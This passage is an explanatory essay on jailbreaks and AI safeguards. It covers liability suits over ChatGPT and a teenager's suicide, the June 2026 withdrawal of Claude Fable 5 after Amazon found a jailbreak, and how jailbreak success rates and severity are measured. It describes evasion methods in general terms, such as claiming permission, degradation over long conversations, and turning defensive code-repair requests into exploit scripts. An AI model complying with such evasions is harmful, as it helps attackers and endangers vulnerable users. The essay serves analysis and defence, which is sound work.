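All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, notes that this label brings in a well-developed and sometimes punitive body of law. If a court instead treated ChatGPT as a service, or its answers as speech, the family would have to rely more on proving negligence, and OpenAI would have more room for free-speech arguments. The closest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case against another chatbot company. The judge let claims of defective design and failure to warn go forward in May 2025, but according to Mondaq the parties settled before she ruled on their merits.

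A company can more easily argue that it could not have foreseen the harm when a user harms someone else, as with the sexualised images that people made with the chatbot Grok. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI can less easily argue that it could not have known what Adam planned, because he repeatedly told ChatGPT what he intended to do.

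### The New York Times and the "hacked" chatbot

OpenAI had blamed a user before, in a case with very different facts. In 2024 it accused The New York Times of paying someone to "hack" ChatGPT. OpenAI said the newspaper had exploited a bug, using deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use, and that the person had needed tens of thousands of attempts to make ChatGPT reproduce Times articles. The newspaper told the court that the hacking claim was false and irrelevant. The claim was clearly irrelevant to one part of the case, which was whether OpenAI had copied the articles to train its models.

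In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the Times's main infringement claims proceed and dismissed some lesser ones. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so he did not decide whether the Times had hacked anything. The hacking accusation came up again in a dispute over evidence, when news publishers sought records of other people's ChatGPT conversations, partly to rebut the claim that they had manufactured their examples. In late 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

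A sensible way to test a word like "hack" is to check whether copied articles turn up in ordinary conversations. If they do, the word is misleading. If they appear only after thousands of deliberate attempts, the word is still an exaggeration, since the Times used the same chat service as everyone else, but OpenAI would have a fair point that the copying is rare. Its rarity matters because the Times also accuses OpenAI of contributing to infringement by its users.

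The argument that the user evaded safeguards fits the Times better than Adam. The newspaper was a well-resourced organisation that set out to obtain a particular output and, by OpenAI's account, needed thousands of attempts to get it. Nobody has suggested that Adam, who was a minor, needed that many.

### When deliberate evasion shifts responsibility

OpenAI still has a serious case. People generally hold someone responsible if they defeat a precaution on purpose, as when a worker takes the guard off a saw or a driver has a sober friend breathe into the car's alcohol lock. Many precautions rely on some honesty from the person they protect. OpenAI had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025, and it can't check why each of them is asking. If it blocked every request that might come from someone lying about their purpose, it would turn away novelists and nurses, and perhaps people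 in distress who are helped by talking. Altman wrote in October 2025 that restrictions adopted for mental-health reasons had made ChatGPT less useful to many people without such problems. No safeguard works every time, so a rule that treated every failure as proof of a defect would classify every chatbot as defective.

The argument is much weaker when the user is a minor. Courts judge a child's carelessness by what they would expect of a child of the same age and experience. California also lets minors cancel most contracts, which makes it harder to hold Adam to terms he accepted at 16. OpenAI replies that its terms required a parent's consent, but it gave its app an age rating that allowed teenagers, and the Raines say it had no system to check for consent. Reliable checks would have drawbacks, since they might require everyone to show identification, but a company that decides against them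 can expect some teenagers to sign up without asking their parents.

The skill needed to get past a safeguard also matters. Removing a saw's guard takes tools and an obvious decision to do something dangerous. If a sentence that any teenager might type gets past a safeguard, it is hard to call the result extraordinary, and harder still if the product suggested the sentence. The Raines list the ease of getting past ChatGPT's safeguards among the dangers that OpenAI should have warned about. The full transcripts would show how far this is true of Adam's conversations as a whole. More than 100 referrals to help is a substantial number, but it is compatible with the Raines' count of 377 flagged messages.

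The most damaging evidence may be what OpenAI knew about long conversations. On the day the family sued, the company published a post acknowledging that as an exchange grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the company was working on the problem. Long conversations are an ordinary way to use ChatGPT, so OpenAI came close to admitting that the safeguards could fail without anyone attacking them.

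It is less clear when OpenAI learned this. Its post, published four months after Adam died, said it had learned this "over time". The Raines infer that the company knew either from testing before the launch or from the months that followed, but only internal records can settle that. They cite test results OpenAI published in August 2025, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on instructions for self-harm when testers asked single questions and 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The tests used different prompts, so the gap may not be due to length alone. It does suggest that OpenAI could have found the weakness earlier if it had looked, and California's duty to warn covers dangers a maker could have known about as well as those it knew about. The Raines also allege that safety staff asked for more time for red teaming before the launch and that Altman overruled them.

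The Raines don't want to rest their case on safeguards weakening in long conversations. They call that explanation a "distraction" from OpenAI's decision to drop the refusal rule. The word "degrade" makes the failure sound like wear in a machine, and they want a jury to see it as OpenAI's choice. They also write that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange, in which case Adam had no safeguard to get past.

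### The case in late 2026

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits against OpenAI. According to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), OpenAI supported the grouping, Matthew Raine opposed it, and Murphy paused all twelve suits until a coordinating judge could take over. By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had taken over and approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes relatives who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

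State governments have since used the evasion argument against OpenAI. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued the company, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the complaints cite easily circumvented safeguards as part of a façade of safety. Because the states accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, they can use each case of a user easily getting past a safeguard as evidence.

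## A model withdrawn over a jailbreak: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government in effect forced Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to withdraw its newest model, Claude Fable 5, three days after launch because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak. The government acted over a weak safeguard before anyone had reported any harm, whereas Matthew and Maria Raine went to court after their son had died.

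Anthropic had released one model in two forms on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the accompanying technical report, Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations that defend important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra classifiers. When a classifier detects a request about hacking or biological weapons, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The safety of the public version depends heavily on these classifiers, because anyone who gets past all the safeguards is in effect using Mythos.

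### From release to withdrawal

Most details of the next few days come from unnamed people on one side or the other. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. This part comes from two people familiar with Amazon, which had little obvious reason to exaggerate because it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

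An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that in a call at 1 p.m. the company was given 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos over a "national security threat", with no further details. The Commerce Department's formal order arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff too. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

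The two sides also disagree about what the government knew beforehand. Anthropic says officials explicitly approved Fable's release. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official says the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Both statements could be true, since Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that some jailbreaks were likely.

Herrera and Nolan write that Anthropic's senior technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable returned to the public.

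Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered questions about the order at a House hearing in July. He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the department. He also said that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and hadn't needed to.

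### One finding, three descriptions

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, posted the government's account that weekend. According to his post, as summarised in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but he refused. This account casts the company as a warden who knows about a hole in the wall and won't repair it. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company never refused to resolve the issue.

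Herrera and Nolan add that officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, but their evidence is second-hand, from other press accounts. Sacks publicly described a request to fix one jailbreak, and he thought the matter "should be easily resolved".

Anthropic first replied that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company had seen a report that it took to be the basis of the order, and it said the flaws Fable had found in other people's software were minor and already known. By 30 June it had test results showing that several weaker models found the same flaws, among them Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models on the same task, and all of them could do it, including the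 much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first programme for paying hackers to report flaws, gave the third description. She read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had made an ordinary defensive request to repair code and had then turned the answer into scripts for testing the repairs. "That is not a guardrail bypass," she concluded. According to The Decoder, she called it "Defense Oriented Prompting" instead.

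Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, which gives her account some weight but also means other outsiders couldn't check it. Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, and she had spent years negotiating to keep export controls from covering defensive security work.

The parties disagree about how to describe what Fable produced. Moussouris called it scripts that test a repair, and Anthropic called it a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Officials heard that it could help in a cyberattack. All three descriptions may be accurate, because a script that tests a repair often has to try the flaw, which an attacker may also want to do. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a security patch alone.

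Moussouris is right that the request was ordinary, but her claim that nobody bypassed anything is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The company says its classifiers block some behaviour that is unlikely to be dangerous, as a precaution, and that Amazon's method elicited one such behaviour. If a jailbreak is any prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, Amazon had found one, though apparently not a dangerous one.

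Anthropic had used a stricter definition a few days earlier. Shortly after the launch, the jailbreak writer Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" Fable. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a spokesperson replied that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The company said Pliny had only got the model to stop refusing and had not defeated the separate classifiers. By that definition Amazon's finding wasn't a jailbreak either, because it gave no meaningful help that weaker models couldn't. Yet Anthropic called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak on 12 June and a minor one on 30 June, which could have left officials who followed both exchanges unsure what the company meant by the word.

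### Narrow jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and the safety margin

Anthropic explained its terms on 30 June with two diagrams that sort computer security requests into three groups. Benign requests include routine debugging. Ambiguous ones, such as looking for security flaws, could come from an attacker or a defender. Harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits, are clearly dangerous. A classifier blocks requests beyond a boundary somewhere in this range.

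Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets the boundary some way into the benign group rather than exactly where the ambiguous requests begin. A request therefore has to look clearly safe to get through. The company calls the probably harmless requests blocked this way the "safety margin" (row A). For Fable, it made the margin much wider than in any previous launch (row B).

The second diagram shows which requests different jailbreaks can get past the classifier. A minor jailbreak (row C) works only for requests in the margin and, sometimes, for ambiguous ones. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable reported by 30 June, including Amazon's, in this row. Only narrow harmful jailbreaks (row D) and universal ones (row E) work for clearly harmful requests.

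A jailbreak's breadth matters because a serious cyberattack usually takes several steps. An intruder may have to find a flaw, exploit it, move between machines and avoid detection, and a jailbreak that helps with only one of these leaves the rest to the intruder's own skill. But a narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous, because "narrow" describes only how many behaviours it unblocks. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that reveals a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software. So the company's better argument about Amazon's finding was that weaker models could do the same things. That argument would have held even if the method had worked on many tasks.

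Before the launch, outside hackers made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak Fable in a public bug bounty, which pays people for the failures they find. They found no universal jailbreak but did find two that worked on specific tasks, according to SC Media. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute got further. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that they had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and had extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works through many steps. Anthropic had said on 12 June that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak, but it maintained on 30 June that nobody had, so it evidently didn't count the Institute's as universal.

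The wide margin affects many people who mean no harm. At launch, Fable's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Malicious sessions are probably much rarer. If, for illustration, one session in 10,000 were malicious and the classifiers interrupted 500, at least 499 of those interruptions would be false positives. Interrupted users still got an answer from Opus 4.8, which is also a capable model.

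Zvi Mowshowitz defends this tradeoff in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that customers were never going to get Mythos without safeguards, so the practical alternative to using Opus 5% of the time was using it all the time. He also thinks Anthropic should bring the rate down to 1% and then 0.1%. His argument is strong for most customers but weaker for people who repair software for a living, because the interruptions fall mainly on their work.

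### A standard of zero

In everyday use, "jailbreak" doesn't allow for a minor case, because a prisoner has either escaped or hasn't, and a single escape counts against the warden. Anthropic's row C would be like an inmate getting into the exercise yard after hours, which nobody would call a jailbreak. If officials heard the word in its ordinary sense, they would ask whether the company had fixed the weakness and count any that remained as a failure. Software engineers, by contrast, expect ordinary flaws in every product, rate them by severity, and rarely withdraw a product over a minor one. AI companies have since begun to rate jailbreaks by severity too.

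This explains how a standard of zero could seem reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the word produced the order, because officials had other reasons to act. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had told officials that it was giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos beyond the 111 they had approved. Officials suspected that one of these organisations, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that suspicions of Chinese access were part of the motive.

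Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused contract terms that the Pentagon wanted, and Brown, in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, thinks the order looks like retaliation. Sacks denied any connection. Brown also finds it odd that the order treated Fable as too dangerous for any foreigner, allies included, but not for Americans. A jailbreak works the same way regardless of the user's nationality, so the order fits a concern about foreign access better than one about a broken safeguard. Officials who already wanted controls may have used the jailbreak as a convenient justification.

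Many security experts object to the standard, whatever the motive behind it. Their first objection is that nobody can meet it. CNAS, a Washington think tank, notes that no model generalises perfectly from its training examples, so there will always be some prompts that a model wrongly answers or wrongly refuses. Anthropic had said much the same on 12 June and added that the standard, if officials applied it to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an obvious interest in making this argument, but CNAS agrees about the technical facts.

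The prediction about halting all deployments was less well supported. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, a jailbreak was intolerable only in a sufficiently powerful model. This rule is more defensible than requiring every model to have no jailbreaks, though it would cover more models as other companies caught up.

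The second objection is that a safeguard strict enough to stop every such request would also stop defenders. Moussouris argued that no one could remove the behaviour in Amazon's report without making the model worse at repairing software. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter opposing the controls, organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," he says in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. He and others feared that companies would remove useful abilities to avoid the same treatment, while attackers kept using foreign models.

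Moussouris had seen something similar happen. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they also covered people who report flaws or respond to attacks. She was among the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions. The parallel is useful but incomplete, because those controls covered tools and information that defenders had to share across borders, while Fable ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, so the company could change the model's behavior for everyone at once.

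### The government's reasons for caution

A regulator could agree with the experts that perfect safeguards are impossible and still conclude that some models, possibly including Fable, shouldn't be on sale. Anthropic had reached that conclusion about Mythos, which it describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than "all but the most skilled human security experts". Fable is the same model with classifiers added. If someone eventually finds a universal jailbreak, as the company expects, the damage will depend on how quickly its staff notice.

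Officials had also just heard alarming news about what Mythos could do. On 11 June, the day of Jassy's calls, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". He was relaying what General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, had told him. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) gives a more modest account, which the Associated Press got from an unnamed official, in which intelligence agencies tested Mythos on their own networks and it identified weaknesses within hours. The official didn't say that Mythos had exploited them that quickly, and nobody has claimed that an outsider got in.

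Even the modest version is a good reason to worry about who can use the model. It is much weaker evidence that Amazon's method gave anyone that ability, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests it didn't. But on 12 June, officials had a report from a credible company, calls from several others, and Anthropic's assurance that the problem was small. They couldn't be sure that a minor jailbreak wouldn't lead to a worse one, since the British testers had extended theirs within days.

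Withdrawal was also reversible, unlike a serious attack. The government lifted the controls after 18 days and let Fable return. The case for pausing the model while someone checked the report would therefore have been fairly strong, at least for the first few days. But it would have justified only a short pause with stated conditions, and by Anthropic's account the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

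### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic got Fable reinstated by training a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports.

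A safeguard that blocks more than 99% of attempts can still let some through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's monitoring is supposed to catch people who keep trying. So if officials ever insisted on a safeguard that nobody could bypass, they ended up accepting one that people could sometimes bypass.

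Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It gave a percentage for the blocked technique but none for the additional false positives, so outsiders can't weigh one against the other. Moussouris had predicted this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she calls it "friendly fire" and points out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they must rely on whatever Fable allows. If she and Anthropic are right that the original finding gave attackers nothing new, the classifier hinders defenders and protects hardly anyone. It may still help if it stops people from building on the technique, but Anthropic has not shown that it does.

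Anthropic also committed to giving the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards it builds in response, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry-wide testing standard. It also opened a channel through HackerOne for reports of possible jailbreaks.

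These commitments are formally voluntary, and an executive order of 2 June had expressly rejected mandatory licensing of new models. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's voluntary process. A person familiar with the dispute had described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime", which seems roughly accurate.

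Lawyers disagree about how strong the legal basis is. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress hadn't designed these powers for publicly available AI used over the internet. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, whom Brown quotes, found the framework at least plausible on its face, but wanted Congress to set guidelines if the government means to switch models on and off.

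### How CNAS would judge the next jailbreak

CNAS published its proposals on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. CNAS keeps the word "jailbreak" but wants officials to assess how much risk each one poses. It assigns most of the work to CAISI and the NSA, which would meet AI companies every month to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. They would also run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. Staff would reproduce each new jailbreak and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, assess its severity, inform the rest of the government and decide what they could safely make public.

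Trying the jailbreak on other models would have been especially useful in June. Anthropic told officials that other models could do what Fable had done, while officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities. A government laboratory could have tested Anthropic's claim directly. Kessler's testimony does not make clear whether anyone in the government did so before the letter went out.

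For the severity assessment, CNAS proposes four measures:

- **Universality:** whether the jailbreak works for a single prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields.
- **Depth:** whether it works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task on its own.
- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting material is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere.
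- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce the method.

If Anthropic's and Moussouris's accounts are correct, Amazon's finding would rate low on universality and unlocks but high on diffusion, because anyone can make an ordinary request to repair code. Its depth is harder to judge from what they published. The overall rating would probably be low, because wide diffusion matters little when the unlocked material is already easy to get.

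The government would then match its response to the rating. The mildest response is to have the developer patch only that jailbreak. Stronger ones are broader corrections to the safeguards, limiting access to users who have verified their identity, and ending public access. Officials could also help likely targets strengthen their own systems, which would also protect them from attackers who use other models. CNAS does not say how to combine the four measures into one rating, or how high the rating must be before the government ends public access.

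## How researchers and companies score jailbreaks

CNAS wanted officials to rate each jailbreak by the risk it poses. Researchers had been scoring jailbreaks for years, but mostly by how often they work. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to get past safeguards that a judge counts as successful. The judge can be a person but is often a program, such as another language model. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI systems, publishes the *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*. A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, leads the table with 1,636 successful attacks in 112,513 conversations, or 1.45%. The same result could be reported as more than 98% of attacks failing or as more than 1,600 succeeding.

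The rate fits the idea of a break-in, since each attempt either gets through or doesn't. It leaves out what the intruder found inside.

### When two success rates are comparable

Researchers use attack success rates to rank models and jailbreak methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such rankings compare different things. A rate is only interesting as an estimate of how likely attacks are to succeed beyond the prompts tested, so researchers have to specify which attacks the estimate covers.

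A fair comparison of jailbreak success rates requires a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, and what access and resources they have. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft divide it into three parts. The success criteria define which answers count as harmful. The goal distribution describes which harmful requests attackers make and how common each one is. The conditions cover what attackers know and what limits they work under. Researchers also need a rule for combining attempts, because they could count a request as answered if the first try works or if any of 50 tries does. Without all this, comparing two rates can be like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

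One study reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the study collected 392 answers to each request with the new method and used a program to pick the most promising, but collected only one answer with the old method. More attempts make at least one success more likely. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A researcher could therefore truthfully report either 2% or 87% for the same model and the same prompts.

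The Microsoft team also tested whether jailbreak methods work better than repeating the plain request. An earlier large comparison had tried 17 methods, with about 50 attempts per request, and the best had a success rate of 88% on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. The Microsoft team made 50 attempts at each of the same requests without a jailbreak and reached 83%. Different judges scored the two tests, so the gap is approximate, but most of the other methods had scored below 60%.

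The 87% in the example depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that 2 requests in every 100 always succeed and the other 98 never do. Then 2% of requests succeed on the first attempt, and still only 2% have succeeded after a hundred attempts each. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, so converting a one-attempt rate into a hundred-attempt rate requires knowing how success varies from one request to another.

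A published rate should therefore at least come with the number of attempts it covers. Gray Swan labels the rate on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* "Chance of a break within one attempt". In November 2026, for requests about chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the figures after 100 attempts would be about 76% and 99.7%. Gemini's rate is about four times Astra's for one attempt, but would be only about a third higher after 100.

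The requests can also be badly chosen. The comparison of 17 methods used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak. The comparison reported that jailbreaks got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to break OpenAI's ban on political activities more than 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political requests and found that only one clearly asked for something the policy forbade.

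Judges make mistakes too, and these matter most when true successes are rare. Imagine 1,000 attempts, of which 20 truly succeed. A judge that catches all 20 but wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 adds 49 false successes. The measured rate is then 69 in 1,000, or 6.9%, although the true rate is 2%. The general formula is

measured rate = *c* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

where *c* is the share of true successes that the judge catches and *f* is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly flags. With this judge, a developer who halved the true rate to 1% would see the measured rate fall only to about 6%, and might conclude that the work had achieved very little.

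Anyone who knows *c* and *f* can calculate the true rate from the measured one. But Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies rarely report a judge's errors separately for each model, and the errors can differ between models. One research team noticed that its judges often mistook a safe response peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. In the Microsoft team's illustration, a judge is 80% accurate on each of two models that fail half the time, yet the models appear to fail 46% and 60% of the time.

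Most jailbreak studies also equate safety with refusal, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, presents an index launched on 1 December that avoids this problem by also rewarding models for answering harmless requests. MLCommons, an industry consortium, reports a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety in normal use and its safety under attack. A small gap is a good result only if the model is safe in normal use, because a model that already gives harmful answers without a jailbreak can't get much worse under attack.

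### Which attackers researchers study

If "jailbreak" and "red team" make people picture an ingenious enemy, researchers might neglect more ordinary attackers. Justin Gilmer and colleagues raised this concern before today's chatbots, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which asked their field for realistic threat models. Researchers were then studying how imperceptible changes to a picture can make a program misidentify it. Gilmer and colleagues objected that few real attackers would have to keep their changes so small. Someone who wanted a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over.

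*How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a talk at a 2025 workshop, makes a similar criticism of jailbreak research. The speaker accepts that studying worst-case adversaries with advanced optimisation methods "has its place", but thinks it takes up a disproportionate share of the literature. Researchers have mostly ignored adversaries who work over several turns of conversation, although these are very common. The speaker also thinks some success rates are an artefact of how newer models respond. These models are less inclined to refuse with a lecture, so a benchmark that expects a flat refusal may count a harmless reply as a successful attack.

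The abstract gives no count of papers or funding, so "disproportionate" is an informed opinion about the field. Even with a count, people would still disagree about the right proportion, and the count wouldn't show that the security vocabulary caused any imbalance. Researchers would have had reason to like automated attacks under any name, because they are cheap to run, need no volunteers and produce a number that the next paper can try to beat.

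Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, provides better evidence about what real attackers do. The security company's researchers collected logs that hackers had left on machines where they used AI tools, and found no sophisticated methods of evasion. Most of the time the hacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. When a model did object, it made little difference. One hacker switched to a version without safeguards, which carried out the request. Another already had working attack software by the time the model began to resist.

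The hackers' results depended largely on their own skill. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), experienced hackers benefited from automating the search for unknown flaws, while novices struggled to get further than building their tools. But one hacker, whom Talos took to be a novice-to-intermediate programmer, scanned 9,180 machines and collected passwords and source code from 54 of them. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that people shouldn't trust model guardrails.

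His advice to companies is sensible, but the logs can't show how often safeguards work. Someone who gave up after the first refusal would have left little for Talos to find. The logs also come from people careless enough to leave them behind, and a more careful attacker might use more careful methods.

Even so, the finding doesn't fit the picture of a break-in very well. A hacker who lies about having permission is more like someone talking his way past a guard who can't check his story. Stricter refusals are a poor remedy, because a security tester who really has permission may ask for exactly the same thing. Anthropic acknowledged this in July 2026, when it explained which requests Fable's classifiers block. It wrote that for much risky security work, the legitimate case differs from the harmful one only in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It expects to block such work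 until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust. Identity checks are therefore at least as important as better refusals.

Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy*, also from August 2026, warns that overreacting to an incident can divert resources from more pressing threats, while trivialising it can hide failings. It recommends some suspicion of other people's metaphors. This is reasonable advice from practitioners, but the article doesn't measure how many resources any metaphor has diverted.

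There is still a good case for studying the most capable attackers. Real attackers may use simple methods only because those methods work. If developers block them, the remaining attackers will try harder ones, and a method that took an expert months to find can spread in an afternoon. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the average attacker matters much less than the best one. Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt from their criticism red teaming that aims only to show a failure is possible, since a single example proves that.

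Some results from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, also support worst-case testing. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared jailbreaks assembled by experts with ones assembled at random by software. The experts' jailbreaks succeeded more often, but on the two weaker models both kinds did best in the same subject areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and subject. Testing with experts therefore seems to reveal much the same weak points that a less skilled attacker would find. The test's design partly explains this agreement, because both kinds used the same components, and the testers left out methods that adapt to a model's responses.

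### Severity scores from software security

An attack success rate gives equal weight to every response the judge marks as a success, whether it is a rude joke or a recipe for nerve gas. For about two decades, software engineers have rated the severity of ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The basic score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much an attack would compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

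AI companies now want something similar, partly because they don't expect jailbreaks to end. The Resilient Cyber newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't establish how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much damage they do. A company that can't eliminate them has to decide which to fix first.

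CVSS is a poor fit for many jailbreaks. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bug-bounty company Intigriti, gives the example of a prompt injection that gets a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's order. CVSS can score this because it is a loss of confidentiality. If the chatbot gives biased or dangerous answers, the harm falls on people, and the system may suffer no loss that CVSS measures.

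Anthropic published a draft alternative, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in the same post in which it explained Fable's classifiers. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported it on 3 July, two days after Fable's return. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. It rests on four criteria:

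- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different attack tasks it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the method.

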